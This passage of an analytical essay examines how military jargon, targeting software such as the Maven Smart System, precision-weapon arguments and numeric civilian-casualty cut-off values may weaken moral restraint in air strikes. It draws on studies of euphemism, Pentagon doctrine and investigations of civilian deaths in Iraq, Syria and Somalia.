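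Cohn's account is valuable because she describes herself before and after learning the language. She was still aghast, every so often, at what she had been discussing so happily, which shows that her standards had not changed. Keeping one's standards but not applying them is close to the definition of moral disengagement. But Cohn was one observer, with no comparison group, and the vocabulary was not the only influence on her. The workshop also offered luxurious rooms, a large honorarium and lecturers who dropped the names of presidents. Anyone who spends a year solving technical puzzles in likeable company might think less about the victims, whatever words they use.

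### Targeting words since Vietnam

Some of the terms that targeting staff use are euphemisms for killing, some are borrowed from industry or sport, and some are only precise shorthand. Critics often treat all military jargon as euphemism.

"Body count" fits none of these descriptions well. The Vietnam War had no front line to track, so American commanders measured progress largely by the number of enemy dead. The term is blunt, yet commanders used it as a measure of output, and an officer's career could depend on the count. *The War Managers* (1977), by the retired general Douglas Kinnard, reports a survey of American generals who had served in Vietnam, in which 61% said the counts were often inflated. The officers who compiled the counts talked about corpses every day, which supports Cohn's doubt that plainer words would be enough.

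The word "neutralize" hides killing. The Phoenix programme, an American and South Vietnamese campaign against the Viet Cong's civilian organization, reported neutralizing more than 80,000 people between 1968 and 1972. About 26,000 of them were killed and the rest were captured or defected, so the total alone does not show how many died. Artillery officers use the word more precisely, to mean putting a unit out of action temporarily, and their manuals have given about 10% casualties as a rule of thumb.

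The term "servicing" a target comes from industry, and Bandura compares it to the work of a public utility. It was in official use by the late 1970s, when the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command, under General Donn Starry, listed "target servicing" among the main tasks of a battle against massed Soviet tanks in Europe. Soldiers may have used it earlier. The army's problem was that Soviet vehicles might appear faster than the defenders could hit them. Mathematicians who study queues use "service" to mean dealing with each arrival, and the army may have taken the word from them. The term describes the problem of advancing tanks fairly well, but it makes an attack on a house with a family in it sound like routine maintenance.

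"Prosecuting" a target can mean hunting it or attacking it, so a listener may not know whether anyone has fired. "Kinetic" distinguishes bombs and bullets from methods such as jamming, hacking or dropping leaflets, a distinction planners need when choosing between them. A White House adviser who was making no such choice called the American bombing of Libya in 2011 "kinetic military action", and the effect was to avoid the word "war".

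The sporting terms come mostly from the drone campaigns. Bandura reports that a "baseball card" summarized the information on a suspected terrorist, and that successful strikes were called "touchdowns" or "jackpots". "Jackpot" is useful because everyone listening knows that the force got the person it was looking for, but it also presents the result as a win. Bandura's list includes "uninhabited aerial vehicle", a stiff but accurate name for a drone, as well as "signature strike", an opaque name for an attack on people whose identities are unknown. "Target folder" is plain shorthand, since a longer name would add no information.

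The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defines collateral damage as unintended or incidental injury or damage to persons or objects that are not lawful targets. The definition includes people, but the term doesn't mention them, so an officer who knows the definition can still use the term without thinking of them.

### Whether wording changes judgement

The psychologists Walker, Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Controlling the narrative* (2021) by asking 1,906 US residents to judge actions described in either agreeable or disagreeable words. People judged an action more favourably when the description said, for example, "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture". More detail about the action weakened the effect but did not remove it. In a conference summary of the same work, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2022) add that participants considered both kinds of description largely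 truthful and trusted the people who used them more than liars. A speaker can therefore make an act look better or worse without seeming to lie.

"Torture" is a harsh word, so part of the difference could come from the word making an act look worse. *‘Let's call a spade a spade, not a gardening tool’*, a study of corporate conduct, deals with this problem by comparing euphemisms with plain terms across six scenarios. Euphemisms made unethical business practices more acceptable, and they also made ethical ones look better.

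Neither study shows that a targeting officer would approve more strikes because of the words used to describe them. The participants were judging other people's actions, and their answers had no consequences. Walker also told PsyPost, in *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs*, that the participants knew nothing about the speaker's biases or interests. Officers do know who wrote the terms they use. The 1975 experiment by Diener and colleagues is closer to an officer's situation because it measured participants' own cruelty, though they were not professionals either.

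Professionals have a strong case for using these terms, because they know what the terms mean and need them to be short. A pilot who hears "cleared hot" knows that the controller has given permission to release a weapon. Under fire, over a bad radio link, a fixed phrase is safer than a sentence that two people might understand differently, and a shared word for stopping an attack can save civilians. Walker and colleagues' result about detail also partly supports this defence. Targeting staff usually know far more about an attack than a survey participant does, so a euphemism should influence them less.

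But people can know what a word means without thinking about it. Cohn knew what every term meant and still stopped thinking about the people the weapons would kill. Other newcomers told her that the language soon stops bothering you and that you come to see it "is not the problem". They may have been right, or they may have been describing how they got used to it. The defence is also weaker for someone who has only a short entry to go on, because people who know less about an act depend more on how it is worded.

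Jargon can also bring social rewards. Walker (2023), in *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, reports eight experiments with a total of 4,828 participants. In the experiments on political language, Democrats and Republicans rated speakers who used their own side's terms as more trustworthy, moral and open-minded than speakers who described the same events neutrally. Military staff are not political partisans, but the finding resembles what happened to Cohn when she spoke plain English, and it suggests a reason people keep using vocabulary they know is slanted.

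### Clicks, columns and percentages

In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the Maven Smart System at a conference run by Palantir, the company that builds it. According to the transcript in Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, he showed how to turn something the software had detected into a proposed target, describing the steps as "left click, right click, left click". The menu option was "Nominate to board". The target then became a card on a board whose columns included "Dynamic", "Pending pairing", "In execution" and "Complete". In a hostile commentary, *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death*, Bivens translates Stanley's phrase "how do we action that target" as how to blow it up or kill it.

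Much of this vocabulary, such as "nominating" and "prosecuting" targets, was in use long before Maven. Stanley was also addressing an industry audience about efficiency, so his talk is weak evidence of how targeting staff speak during a strike. Calling the target a "detection" is a more distinctive change. In the older systems, he said, people were "literally moving detections left and right". A detection is an output of the software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that computer vision finds possible targets in live video and marks them with a yellow box. An officer who speaks of moving a detection is talking about the mark, but the weapon will hit whatever is inside the box.

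The journalist Katrina Manson told the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that Maven's originator wanted a digital map with a white dot that a user could click on, take the coordinates of and target. Lawfare's review of her book describes an early demonstration, for which a start-up received $120,000 to train a model to put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared.

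Showing targets as cards on a board also turns them into a queue, much as the word "servicing" did in speech. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for its targeting software, compares the screen to a kanban board, which factories and offices use to track jobs. Users see only the stages they are permitted to see, so an imagery analyst might have columns for targets under investigation and targets sent for approval, but none for the strike or its results. Armies separated such information before this software, usually for security. The board makes that separation part of the analyst's everyday view of the work, which could strengthen diffusion of responsibility.

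The same brochure describes features that could work against disengagement. The software can require approvals for sensitive targets, warn users about protected sites and record every change to a target's entry. That record would make blame harder to avoid than it would be with a paper form that had no such record.

Cohn's stronger claim fits the screens better than a complaint about euphemism does. According to Flecto, the software in the demonstration recommended a weapon after weighing munition type, time to target, distance and fuel. None of those criteria concerns the people nearby, although the system may consider them at another step. Palantir's *Common Interfaces Across Domains*, a 2026 guide for programmers, lists the kinds of object its defence software can handle. The list includes "Targetable Entity", "Collateral Concern Candidate", units, facilities and ammunition, but nothing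 with "person" or "civilian" in its name. People might still appear under a general heading such as "Intelligence Subject".

Percentages can also be misread. The final panel in the demonstration showed "No collateral damage" beside ">95%". This most likely means that a person or program was more than 95% confident that there was none, but a hurried reader could take it as a measurement of the damage itself. Commanders need to know how certain an assessment is, but the number is useful only if they also know who made the assessment and what they could see.

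The same software, Maven, now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley*. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, cites a Pentagon official who counts more than 100,000 users. Most of them presumably never propose a strike. Those who do may use the same gestures that their colleagues use to manage supplies, which could help make killing routine in the way Kelman described. The experiments on euphemism did not test this, and a familiar interface may also reduce errors.

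The language around these systems can also leave out the people who use them. In *Don't blame AI for the Iran school bombing*, letters to the *Guardian* in 2026, Lawton and Mellor object that the phrase "AI error" removes the human subject from the sentence. Bandura gave a comic example of the same habit, in which a driver told the police that a telephone pole was approaching and had struck his car as he tried to swerve out of its way.

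Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, does mention people when he talks about killing. In remarks reported in heise's *Palantir defends its role in the kill chain*, he said he was proud to help American soldiers come home, which sometimes means that "people on the other side don't go home". This is still a euphemism for killing, and he combines it with a moral justification and, as Bandura would expect, with pride.

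### One entry in plain words

The following entry is invented, but its labels and figures come from the demonstration:

> Computer Vision Detection. Dynamic. Paired: STRYKER1, top match. Time to target 4m 23s. Functionally destroyed >95%. No collateral damage >95%. Complete.

In plain words, a program marked a vehicle in aerial video, and somebody proposed attacking it although it was not on the list of planned targets. The software recommended using an armoured vehicle with a heavy machine gun, which could attack in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Somebody agreed, and the crew fired. Somebody is now almost certain that the target no longer works and that the attack harmed no bystanders.

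| Term | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Computer Vision Detection | Who was in the vehicle, and why anyone thought they were enemies |
| Dynamic | How long anyone had to check |
| Paired, top match | Who accepted the recommendation |
| Time to target | That this was also time in which someone could have called off the attack |
| Functionally destroyed | What happened to the people inside |
| No collateral damage >95% | Who looked for harm, and what they could see |
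| Complete | Whether anyone will look again |

The plain version makes it clear that people chose to attack and fired a weapon. It still omits who was in the vehicle, because the original entry did not include that information. "Vehicle" accurately described what Maven detected near Barisha in 2019, and the commander would not have learned from any synonym about the three friends coming home from the olive press.

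The missing facts may be elsewhere in the system. Palantir's brochure describes separate tabs for a target's profile, the intelligence on it and the history of changes. An officer with the right permissions could open them before agreeing to a strike, but may have little time to do so. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a newer product marketed for its speed. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports trials in which a soldier approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet, where the small screen would make a long file harder to read.

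## Precision as a moral argument for more strikes (1991–2019)

Nuclear strategists had talked about "surgical strikes" that nobody had carried out. In the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait, commanders showed reporters video of what looked like such strikes. In one clip, from a briefing on 30 January, a vehicle on a bridge passes through the crosshairs and gets clear just before a bomb hits. General Norman Schwarzkopf called the driver the luckiest man in Iraq, and the reporters laughed.

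Most of the bombing did not resemble the clips. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), an evaluation by US congressional auditors, found that guided weapons made up only 8% of the tonnage dropped but 84% of the cost of munitions. The Pentagon and its contractors had spoken of destroying each target with one bomb, but aircraft dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target they destroyed. Pilots told the auditors that they could not always tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether an earlier attack had destroyed it.

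In the deadliest error of the air war, on 13 February 1991, American aircraft dropped two laser-guided bombs on a building in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad where more than 400 civilians were sheltering. The guidance worked and both bombs hit the building, which American planners believed was a military command centre.

Guidance later became cheap. By the late 1990s, the US Air Force could turn an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one with a kit that cost roughly $20,000. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, about two-thirds of the munitions coalition aircraft used were guided. By then, the claim that American bombs usually land where crews aim them, mostly false in 1991, was mostly true.

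### A duty to use drones

The philosopher Bradley Strawser made the most careful moral case for precise remote weapons in *Moral Predators* (2010). He argues that someone who orders another person to do a worthwhile job should not expose that person to a risk of death that doesn't help get the job done. This is why police send a robot to a suspected bomb when they have one. Strawser concludes that if a drone can carry out a justified attack as well as a crewed aircraft, commanders have a duty to use the drone.

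Strawser required that the attack be justified in the first place and that the drone be at least as good as the alternative at telling fighters from civilians. He thought the evidence suggested that it was. He also considered the worry that safe weapons make war too easy, and replied that it would count against anything else that protects soldiers.

The law professor Kenneth Anderson gave more weight to the people on the ground in *The Case for Drones* (2013). A drone crew can watch a target for hours and wait until he is alone. Bandura reports Anderson's conclusion that not developing and using such weapons would be immoral, and counters with the example of the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. American commandos killed bin Laden and, Bandura writes, spared the women and children, whereas a missile would have killed many of them. The commandos did kill one woman, but the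 example still shows that whether a drone counts as humane depends on what it is compared with.

Both arguments use advantageous comparison, since they compare a strike with a bloodier way of doing the same thing. They also supply a moral justification, because the attacker can think of the bystanders he spared. Neither feature makes the arguments wrong, but comparing two weapons helps an officer decide only which to use, not whether to attack. If he feels that choosing the accurate bomb has settled the moral question, he has less reason to ask who is in the house.

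Claims about precision can also affect how people judge a strike afterwards. In *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, Talbert and Wolfendale argue that if everyone believes the weapon is precise and the military is careful, any civilian death looks like an accident for which nobody is to blame. They cite the political scientist Neta Crawford, who found that civilian deaths rose and fell as the United States changed its rules for using force, so many of those deaths were avoidable. They accept that perhaps no participant in a strike knew civilians would die, but argue that people can be blameworthy for missing a danger they would have noticed had they cared enough. This argument is persuasive when applied to the institution, which sets the rules and can see the pattern of deaths, but it is harder to apply to an analyst who saw only part of one file.

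### Safer strikes and more deaths

An accurate weapon hits the point its crew chose, even if they chose the wrong one. Bandura makes this objection about drones, warning that accurate strikes based on faulty intelligence can be disastrous for civilians. When a house is misidentified as a target, accuracy can make the mistake deadlier, because an inaccurate bomb might have missed.

A separate objection is that more precise weapons can increase total civilian deaths if they lead to more strikes. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a year that kill two civilians each on average, for a total of 200 deaths. Better weapons then halve the average to one. Because each strike now kills fewer civilians, the air force carries out 300 strikes a year, and 300 civilians die. When deaths per strike halve, total deaths fall only if the number of strikes less than doubles.

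Economists call this a rebound effect. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. The restraints on air strikes include expense, the danger to pilots and the political damage from civilian deaths. In Bandura's theory, self-condemnation is another restraint, and a weapon that makes killing feel humane weakens it.

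Defenders reply that precision weapons should be compared with the weapons an army would otherwise have used. They are right about the 100 strikes in the example that would have happened anyway, where better weapons save 100 lives. The other 200 strikes kill 200 people. If the army would otherwise have left those targets alone, the fact that older bombs would have killed 400 is no defence. But if it would otherwise have used an artillery barrage or a ground assault through a town, the defenders may be right about those strikes as well.

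To settle the matter, researchers would need to know which targets commanders rejected before and after the new weapons arrived, and what they would have used without those weapons. They would also need investigations on the ground to find out who died. The best test would be a war in which some units received precise weapons earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the fighting. Armed forces hold some of this information but publish very little of it.

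### What investigators found on the ground

In December 2021 the *New York Times* published the Civilian Casualty Files, more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon assessments of reports that air strikes had harmed civilians in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The newspaper obtained them through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. Its reporter Azmat Khan visited about 100 strike sites and interviewed survivors.

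The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. Its investigators almost never went to a site or spoke to a witness, and none of the assessments led to a finding of wrongdoing. The military blamed misidentification in about 4% of the cases it accepted. At the sites Khan visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. In one 2015 case, American forces attacked a building in the Iraqi city of Ramadi after watching a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into it. A review concluded that the object was "a person of small stature", meaning a child.

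The files cover only strikes that somebody had complained about, so they cannot be used to calculate how often strikes harm civilians. Khan and Anand Gopal had estimated that rate in an earlier investigation, *The Uncounted* (2017), by visiting the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, whereas the coalition's figures implied one civilian death for every 157 strikes. For the whole war, the coalition has acknowledged killing 1,417 civilians, while Airwars estimates at least 8,300.

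Captain Bill Urban, spokesman for US Central Command, told the *Times* that mistakes happen "even with the best technology in the world" and that the military tries to learn from them. That may be true of each case, but it does not explain why the military's methods for finding mistakes missed so many.

Larry Lewis, who led several studies of civilian casualties for the Pentagon, did compare weapons directly, using classified data on air strikes in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. The two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions, and Lewis's co-author Sarah Holewinski attributed the result to how people used the technology. The finding still counts against Strawser's assumption that drones are at least as discriminating. These investigations show that the official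 figures, on which claims of humane war often rested, were far too low, but not how many civilians unguided bombs would have killed in the same places.

### Project Maven's first users switched it off

Drones also produced more video than anyone could watch. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes five people who stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, formally approved Project Maven, which was to use computer vision to find objects in the footage. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran it. Officials said publicly at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson concludes that targeting was the intention.

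The people who built Maven extended the argument about precision from hitting targets to finding them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Cukor gave some contractors a book about the rescue of Yazidi women from the Islamic State, and believed that better intelligence might have made an American rescue possible. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, a member of the Maven team wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. The claim has some merit, because an Air Force review found that a child was visible in the video about two minutes before the launch, and software might have marked the child. But the crew had followed the car for hours believing that its driver, an aid worker, was a terrorist, and a program that labels cars and people would not have corrected that belief.

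Not everyone on the project had humane aims. One job applicant wrote that he wanted "to reduce the non-American population", and the early team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered him the job.

Work wanted the software in use by the end of 2017, and in December the team installed it at Baledogle in Somalia, where American special forces were fighting the militant group al-Shabaab. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause less trouble, and partly because one member knew a commander. The software checked each frame of video separately, so its marks flickered and distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using it. Kraus writes that the operators disconnected it, and that more than half of its detections were wrong even after a contractor had persuaded them to try again. But during a live raid it marked a person hiding in bushes whom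 none of the human screeners had seen, which won over some sceptics.

In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept published Shabibi's analysis of civilian harm in Somalia, covering the two years on either side of Maven's arrival. The figures below come from a summary of that analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the other figures.

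| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Roughly two-thirds of the increase in deaths therefore came from the larger number of strikes, and the rest from more deaths per strike. Strikes in Somalia became more frequent and, on these figures, deadlier, so this is not the rebound effect, which requires strikes to become safer.

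In reply to the analysis, a spokesperson for Palantir said Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians. The figures do not support that, but Maven was only one of several changes in the American campaign. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm each one caused. The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the period before Maven covers both strict and loose rules.

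The counts also have weaknesses. Only about 9 strikes in the first period and just over 30 in the second reportedly harmed civilians, so chance could explain the difference in rates. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, so the source of the data changed partway through the second period. Most importantly, nobody outside the military knows which strikes Maven aided, and its users had switched it off for part of the second period. Shabibi acknowledges most of these problems and calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role.

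Later figures also suggest that policy mattered more. Trump loosened the rules again when he returned to office in 2025. DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports 124 strikes in Somalia that year, more than under Presidents Bush, Obama and Biden combined. DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) reports that US Africa Command had acknowledged another 106 for 2026 by 3 December. The command stopped publishing casualty estimates in 2025, so a similar comparison for these years could not include them.

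### The van near Barisha

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) drew on the military's own review of the October 2019 strike on Barakat and his two friends. According to the review, the van was at an intersection near the raid at 11:26 p.m. It then drove 165 metres towards American troops without any warning directed at it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired across the road 15 to 20 metres ahead of the van. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. Helicopters then hit the van, and when the men ran from it, American forces fired at them again.

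NPR published this three years before Manson's book revealed Maven's part in the strike. By her account, the software may be why anyone noticed the van in time to attack it. But people, not the software, inferred from the van's failure to stop that the men inside were enemies, and chose to fire on them as they fled.

The military held the victims responsible, and nothing public suggests that anyone involved blamed the machine or felt that it had made the decision. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* describes the 14-page review in which the military concluded that the men had shown "hostile intent" by ignoring the warning shots. A pilot had reported explosions from the van that seemed to indicate weapons on board, but the reviewers could not determine what they were. The reviewers questioned the truthfulness of NPR's sources and apparently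 never contacted Barakat. One analyst recommended adding a short top-secret annex with any intelligence showing that the men were fighters. In March 2023 Central Command said it could find no record that anyone had written it.

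## Numeric limits on civilian deaths (2003–2022)

Before a planned air strike, American staff estimate how many civilians it will hurt. For about fifteen years, they compared that estimate with a number their superiors had set in advance. If the estimate was higher, someone more senior had to approve the strike.

### A legal rule without a number

The rule of proportionality forbids civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Its best-known wording is in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on estimating damage, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), contains almost the same rule.

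Neither document sets a numeric limit on civilian deaths. The number that makes an attack unlawful depends on the military advantage, so an attack that kills dozens of civilians can be lawful while one that kills a single civilian for almost no gain can be unlawful. An officer has to weigh lives against military gain before he knows what either will be, and the two have no common unit, so two conscientious officers can disagree about the same strike.

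A fixed legal limit would be easier to apply, but an enemy would also know how many civilians to keep nearby. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, similarly told the trade publication Defense Daily that if attacks were always illegal when civilians were certain to die, fighters would have a reason to surround themselves with civilians, as many already do.

The American instruction has a formula for the expected harm but none for the military advantage that the harm is weighed against in this judgement.

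### Estimating the harm

Analysts work through up to five levels, and normally stop at the first one where the result is "low".

| Level | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms the target and looks for civilian sites within range of almost any conventional American weapon |
| 2 | Draws a smaller danger zone, assuming a precision-guided weapon |
| 3 | Chooses a particular warhead and fuze |
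| 4 | Has the weapon explode underground or inside the target, and considers how strong the nearby buildings are |
| 5 | Estimates the number of civilian casualties |

A low result can still carry some risk. At the first three levels, the zone ends where a person standing in the open in summer clothing has less than a 10% chance of a serious or fatal wound.

Only the fifth level produces a number of people:

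> casualties = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 if any part of a building lies in the inner half of the danger zone, and 0.25 if the building reaches only the outer half. Suppose a bomb would affect 6,000 square feet of an apartment block, and the tables for that country give five people per 1,000 square feet at night, or 30 people in total. If the block reaches the inner half of the zone, the estimate is 30 casualties. If the analyst can move the aim point so that the block reaches only the outer half, the estimate falls to 8 or fewer. Casualties here include the injured, although officials usually describe the limits in terms of deaths.

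This work can save lives, because it makes staff look for a smaller weapon, a different angle or a better time. *Conduct of the air war*, a Red Cross reprint of findings by Human Rights Watch, quotes a senior US Central Command official as saying that the Air Force reviewed strikes in Iraq "with excruciating pain".

The Joint Chiefs of Staff also exclude from the estimate weapons that malfunction and people whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, so it would not have included three friends on their way home from an olive press. The estimate also depends on staff identifying the target correctly. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs acknowledged that misidentification caused most incidents of collateral damage, a far larger share than the military later admitted in Iraq and Syria.

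The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), the version in force during most of the war against Islamic State, also excludes secondary explosions, which happen when a bomb sets off something else. On 17 March 2017 an American bomb aimed at two snipers in a building in west Mosul killed more than 100 civilians inside. Pentagon investigators concluded that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State. Brigadier General John Richardson, who approved the strike, did not know that the civilians were there, and the investigating officer wrote that Richardson would have refused if he had known. If so, his moral standards were still active, but he lacked the facts he needed to apply them. But he also approved the strike without a recent view of who had gone inside, because bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building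 for two days.

People outside the military, and perhaps inside it too, cannot tell how accurate the estimates usually were. Marc Garlasco, who helped choose targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his team had relied on old census figures, and that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen the Pentagon reconcile predicted deaths with actual ones. A Pentagon spokesman, Mike Howard, replied that too many things affect civilian deaths to isolate the effect of any one estimating tool. Larry Lewis, who had compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan, strongly disagreed, saying that such statistics were practical, and were necessary because predicted and actual harm differed. Some of these tools were automated by 2009, so officers were relying on computer-aided figures of unknown accuracy years before software proposed targets to them.

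### The cut-off value

At the end of the fifth level, staff compared the casualty estimate with the "non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value" in the operation's rules of engagement. If the estimate was above the cut-off, the result was "high", and the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they had delegated it. Otherwise the result was "low". With a cut-off of 30, staff would record an estimate of 29 casualties as "low". The label is accurate relative to the limit, but it is a euphemism for 29 dead or injured people.

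Retired Colonel Peter Gersten, who ran the Predator drone operations cell, told Defense Daily that the limits began with a cancelled strike on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. The crew of an armed Predator watched the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leave his house in Kandahar, but a military lawyer in Florida stopped the attack because four unidentified people were around him. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and American forces never killed him.

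According to Gersten, Central Command held a conference some months later to agree on numbers in advance, mainly for use against lawyers and other "second guessers". If the limit was six and four people were near the target, a general could attack without further argument. This is one officer's recollection, and he plainly thought the lawyer was wrong. If he is right, the limit began as a way to cut short an argument about civilians, whereas under the later definition it is a reason to consult someone.

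Gersten thinks drones made the change possible, because everyone who could see the video felt entitled to take part in a judgement that had belonged to the commander. Bandura's theory would predict that responsibility becomes more diffuse as more people are involved, but in Kandahar one of the extra people took responsibility for saying no.

The limit for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 30. According to Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion*, Garlasco said in 2007 that an attack on Saddam Hussein expected to kill up to 29 people was "not a problem", but that 30 required approval from President George W. Bush or Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The *New York Times* reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than 50 strikes above the limit and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. Senator John Kerry later asked the Pentagon in writing whether the policy continued, but he gave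 the limit as 50, perhaps because he had confused it with the number of strikes. Common Dreams' *How Many Civilian Deaths Are Acceptable* (2009) reprinted his question.

Human Rights Watch found that none of the 50 acknowledged attacks on Iraqi leaders in the 2003 Iraq war killed the intended target. The expected military advantage was as uncertain as the expected civilian harm, but the staff had no worksheet for estimating the advantage.

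Fewer figures are public for Afghanistan. Gersten said that the limit depended on the target, with 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander. It could also depend on whose aircraft carried out the strike. According to the Joint Staff's briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), American rules of engagement applied to American aircraft in Afghanistan and other rules applied to allied aircraft.

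In the war against Islamic State, the limit on civilian deaths was zero for most targets until the end of 2016, when the rules loosened. British drone crews also worked to a limit of zero. Officers have reported far higher limits in Gaza. A former official told BuzzFeed News, in *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, that there was no clear method for setting the limit in Syria. Staff often used their own assessments, weighing military aims against the possible backlash from killing civilians. The limit looked objective to the officers who received it, although it was based on the same kind of judgement it partly replaced.

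### Equal estimates and running totals

Suppose staff estimate that each of two strikes will kill ten civilians. One would destroy a rocket launcher whose crew is about to fire at a crowded town. The other would destroy a store of spare uniforms. The first may well be lawful, and the second almost certainly is not. Both fall below a limit of 20, and both would go to a higher commander under a limit of five. The limit cannot distinguish between them because the estimate does not include military value.

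Setting different limits for different targets, as with bin Laden, partly solves this problem. But a target's category is a crude measure of what a strike will achieve. A senior commander may be directing an imminent attack or may have lost his influence a year ago.

Suppose an officer may approve any strike expected to kill up to 20 civilians, and he approves 100 strikes in a month. He stays within his authority even if the expected deaths total 2,000, and nobody has to decide whether the month's operations justify that many deaths. This gap can also exist without numeric limits, because lawyers usually assess proportionality separately for each attack. A command could narrow it by requiring a new review whenever the running total of expected deaths passes a threshold such as 200.

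The figure of 2,000 is a maximum, and the real total depends on how close the strikes come to the limit. CJTF-OIR's *Monthly Civilian Casualty Report* (2019), from the command that led the war against Islamic State, counts 34,706 strikes and at least 1,347 civilians killed by the end of October 2019, or about one death for every 26 strikes. Airwars' much higher estimate of deaths would make it about one for every four. On either count, most strikes killed far fewer people than the higher limits allowed, though the average does not show disasters such as the one in Mosul.

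### Review or permission

A limit may weaken an officer's sense of responsibility, depending on how he is supposed to use it. If he must consult a general when he expects more than 20 deaths, he still has to judge every smaller strike himself. If his orders instead allow him to accept up to 20 deaths, he can easily displace responsibility onto the rule and feel that someone has already made the judgement for him, even though the people who wrote the rule never saw the strike.

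American doctrine combined the two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff called the cut-off value the "primary decision aid" for whether a strike could go ahead and who could approve it. The law still applied below the limit, but the procedure required less of staff. For example, they added a "Night attack only" restriction only if the daytime estimate of civilian deaths exceeded the cut-off and the night-time estimate did not. If three deaths were expected by day and none at night, a limit of zero would move the strike to night. Under a limit of 20, the worksheet would not call for the restriction, although the commander would still have a legal duty to take feasible precautions. A limit on civilian deaths can therefore end up permitting avoidable ones, even if nobody wants more civilians to die.

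Talbert and Wolfendale argue that people who believe civilian deaths are inevitable have little motive to ask whether they could have avoided a particular one. A limit above zero may encourage that belief, because the plan then allows for some deaths.

Supporters of limits worry about what officers might do without them. Sarah Holewinski, then at Human Rights Watch, told Defense Daily that a limit forces a conversation about which civilian casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, thought that air crews and their commanders were too far removed from the people below and needed such a check. A limit also counters some of the mechanisms that Bandura describes. Staff have to write down how many people they expect to kill, which makes the consequences harder to ignore. Above the limit, a particular person has to approve the strike, and superiors cannot so easily avoid asking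 what their subordinates are doing. If one office has to approve all the deadliest strikes, somebody there can also add them up.

Woods said there was strong evidence that lower limits reduce civilian harm. This is plausible, but the war against Islamic State is a poor test. When civilian deaths rose sharply in 2017, the rules had already loosened, but the coalition was also fighting for the crowded cities of Mosul and Raqqa. Deptula argued that a limit of zero goes well beyond what the law requires and backfires, because it slows the campaign and gives a group like Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. He may be right in some cases, but his argument is the kind of advantageous comparison that Bandura distrusts.

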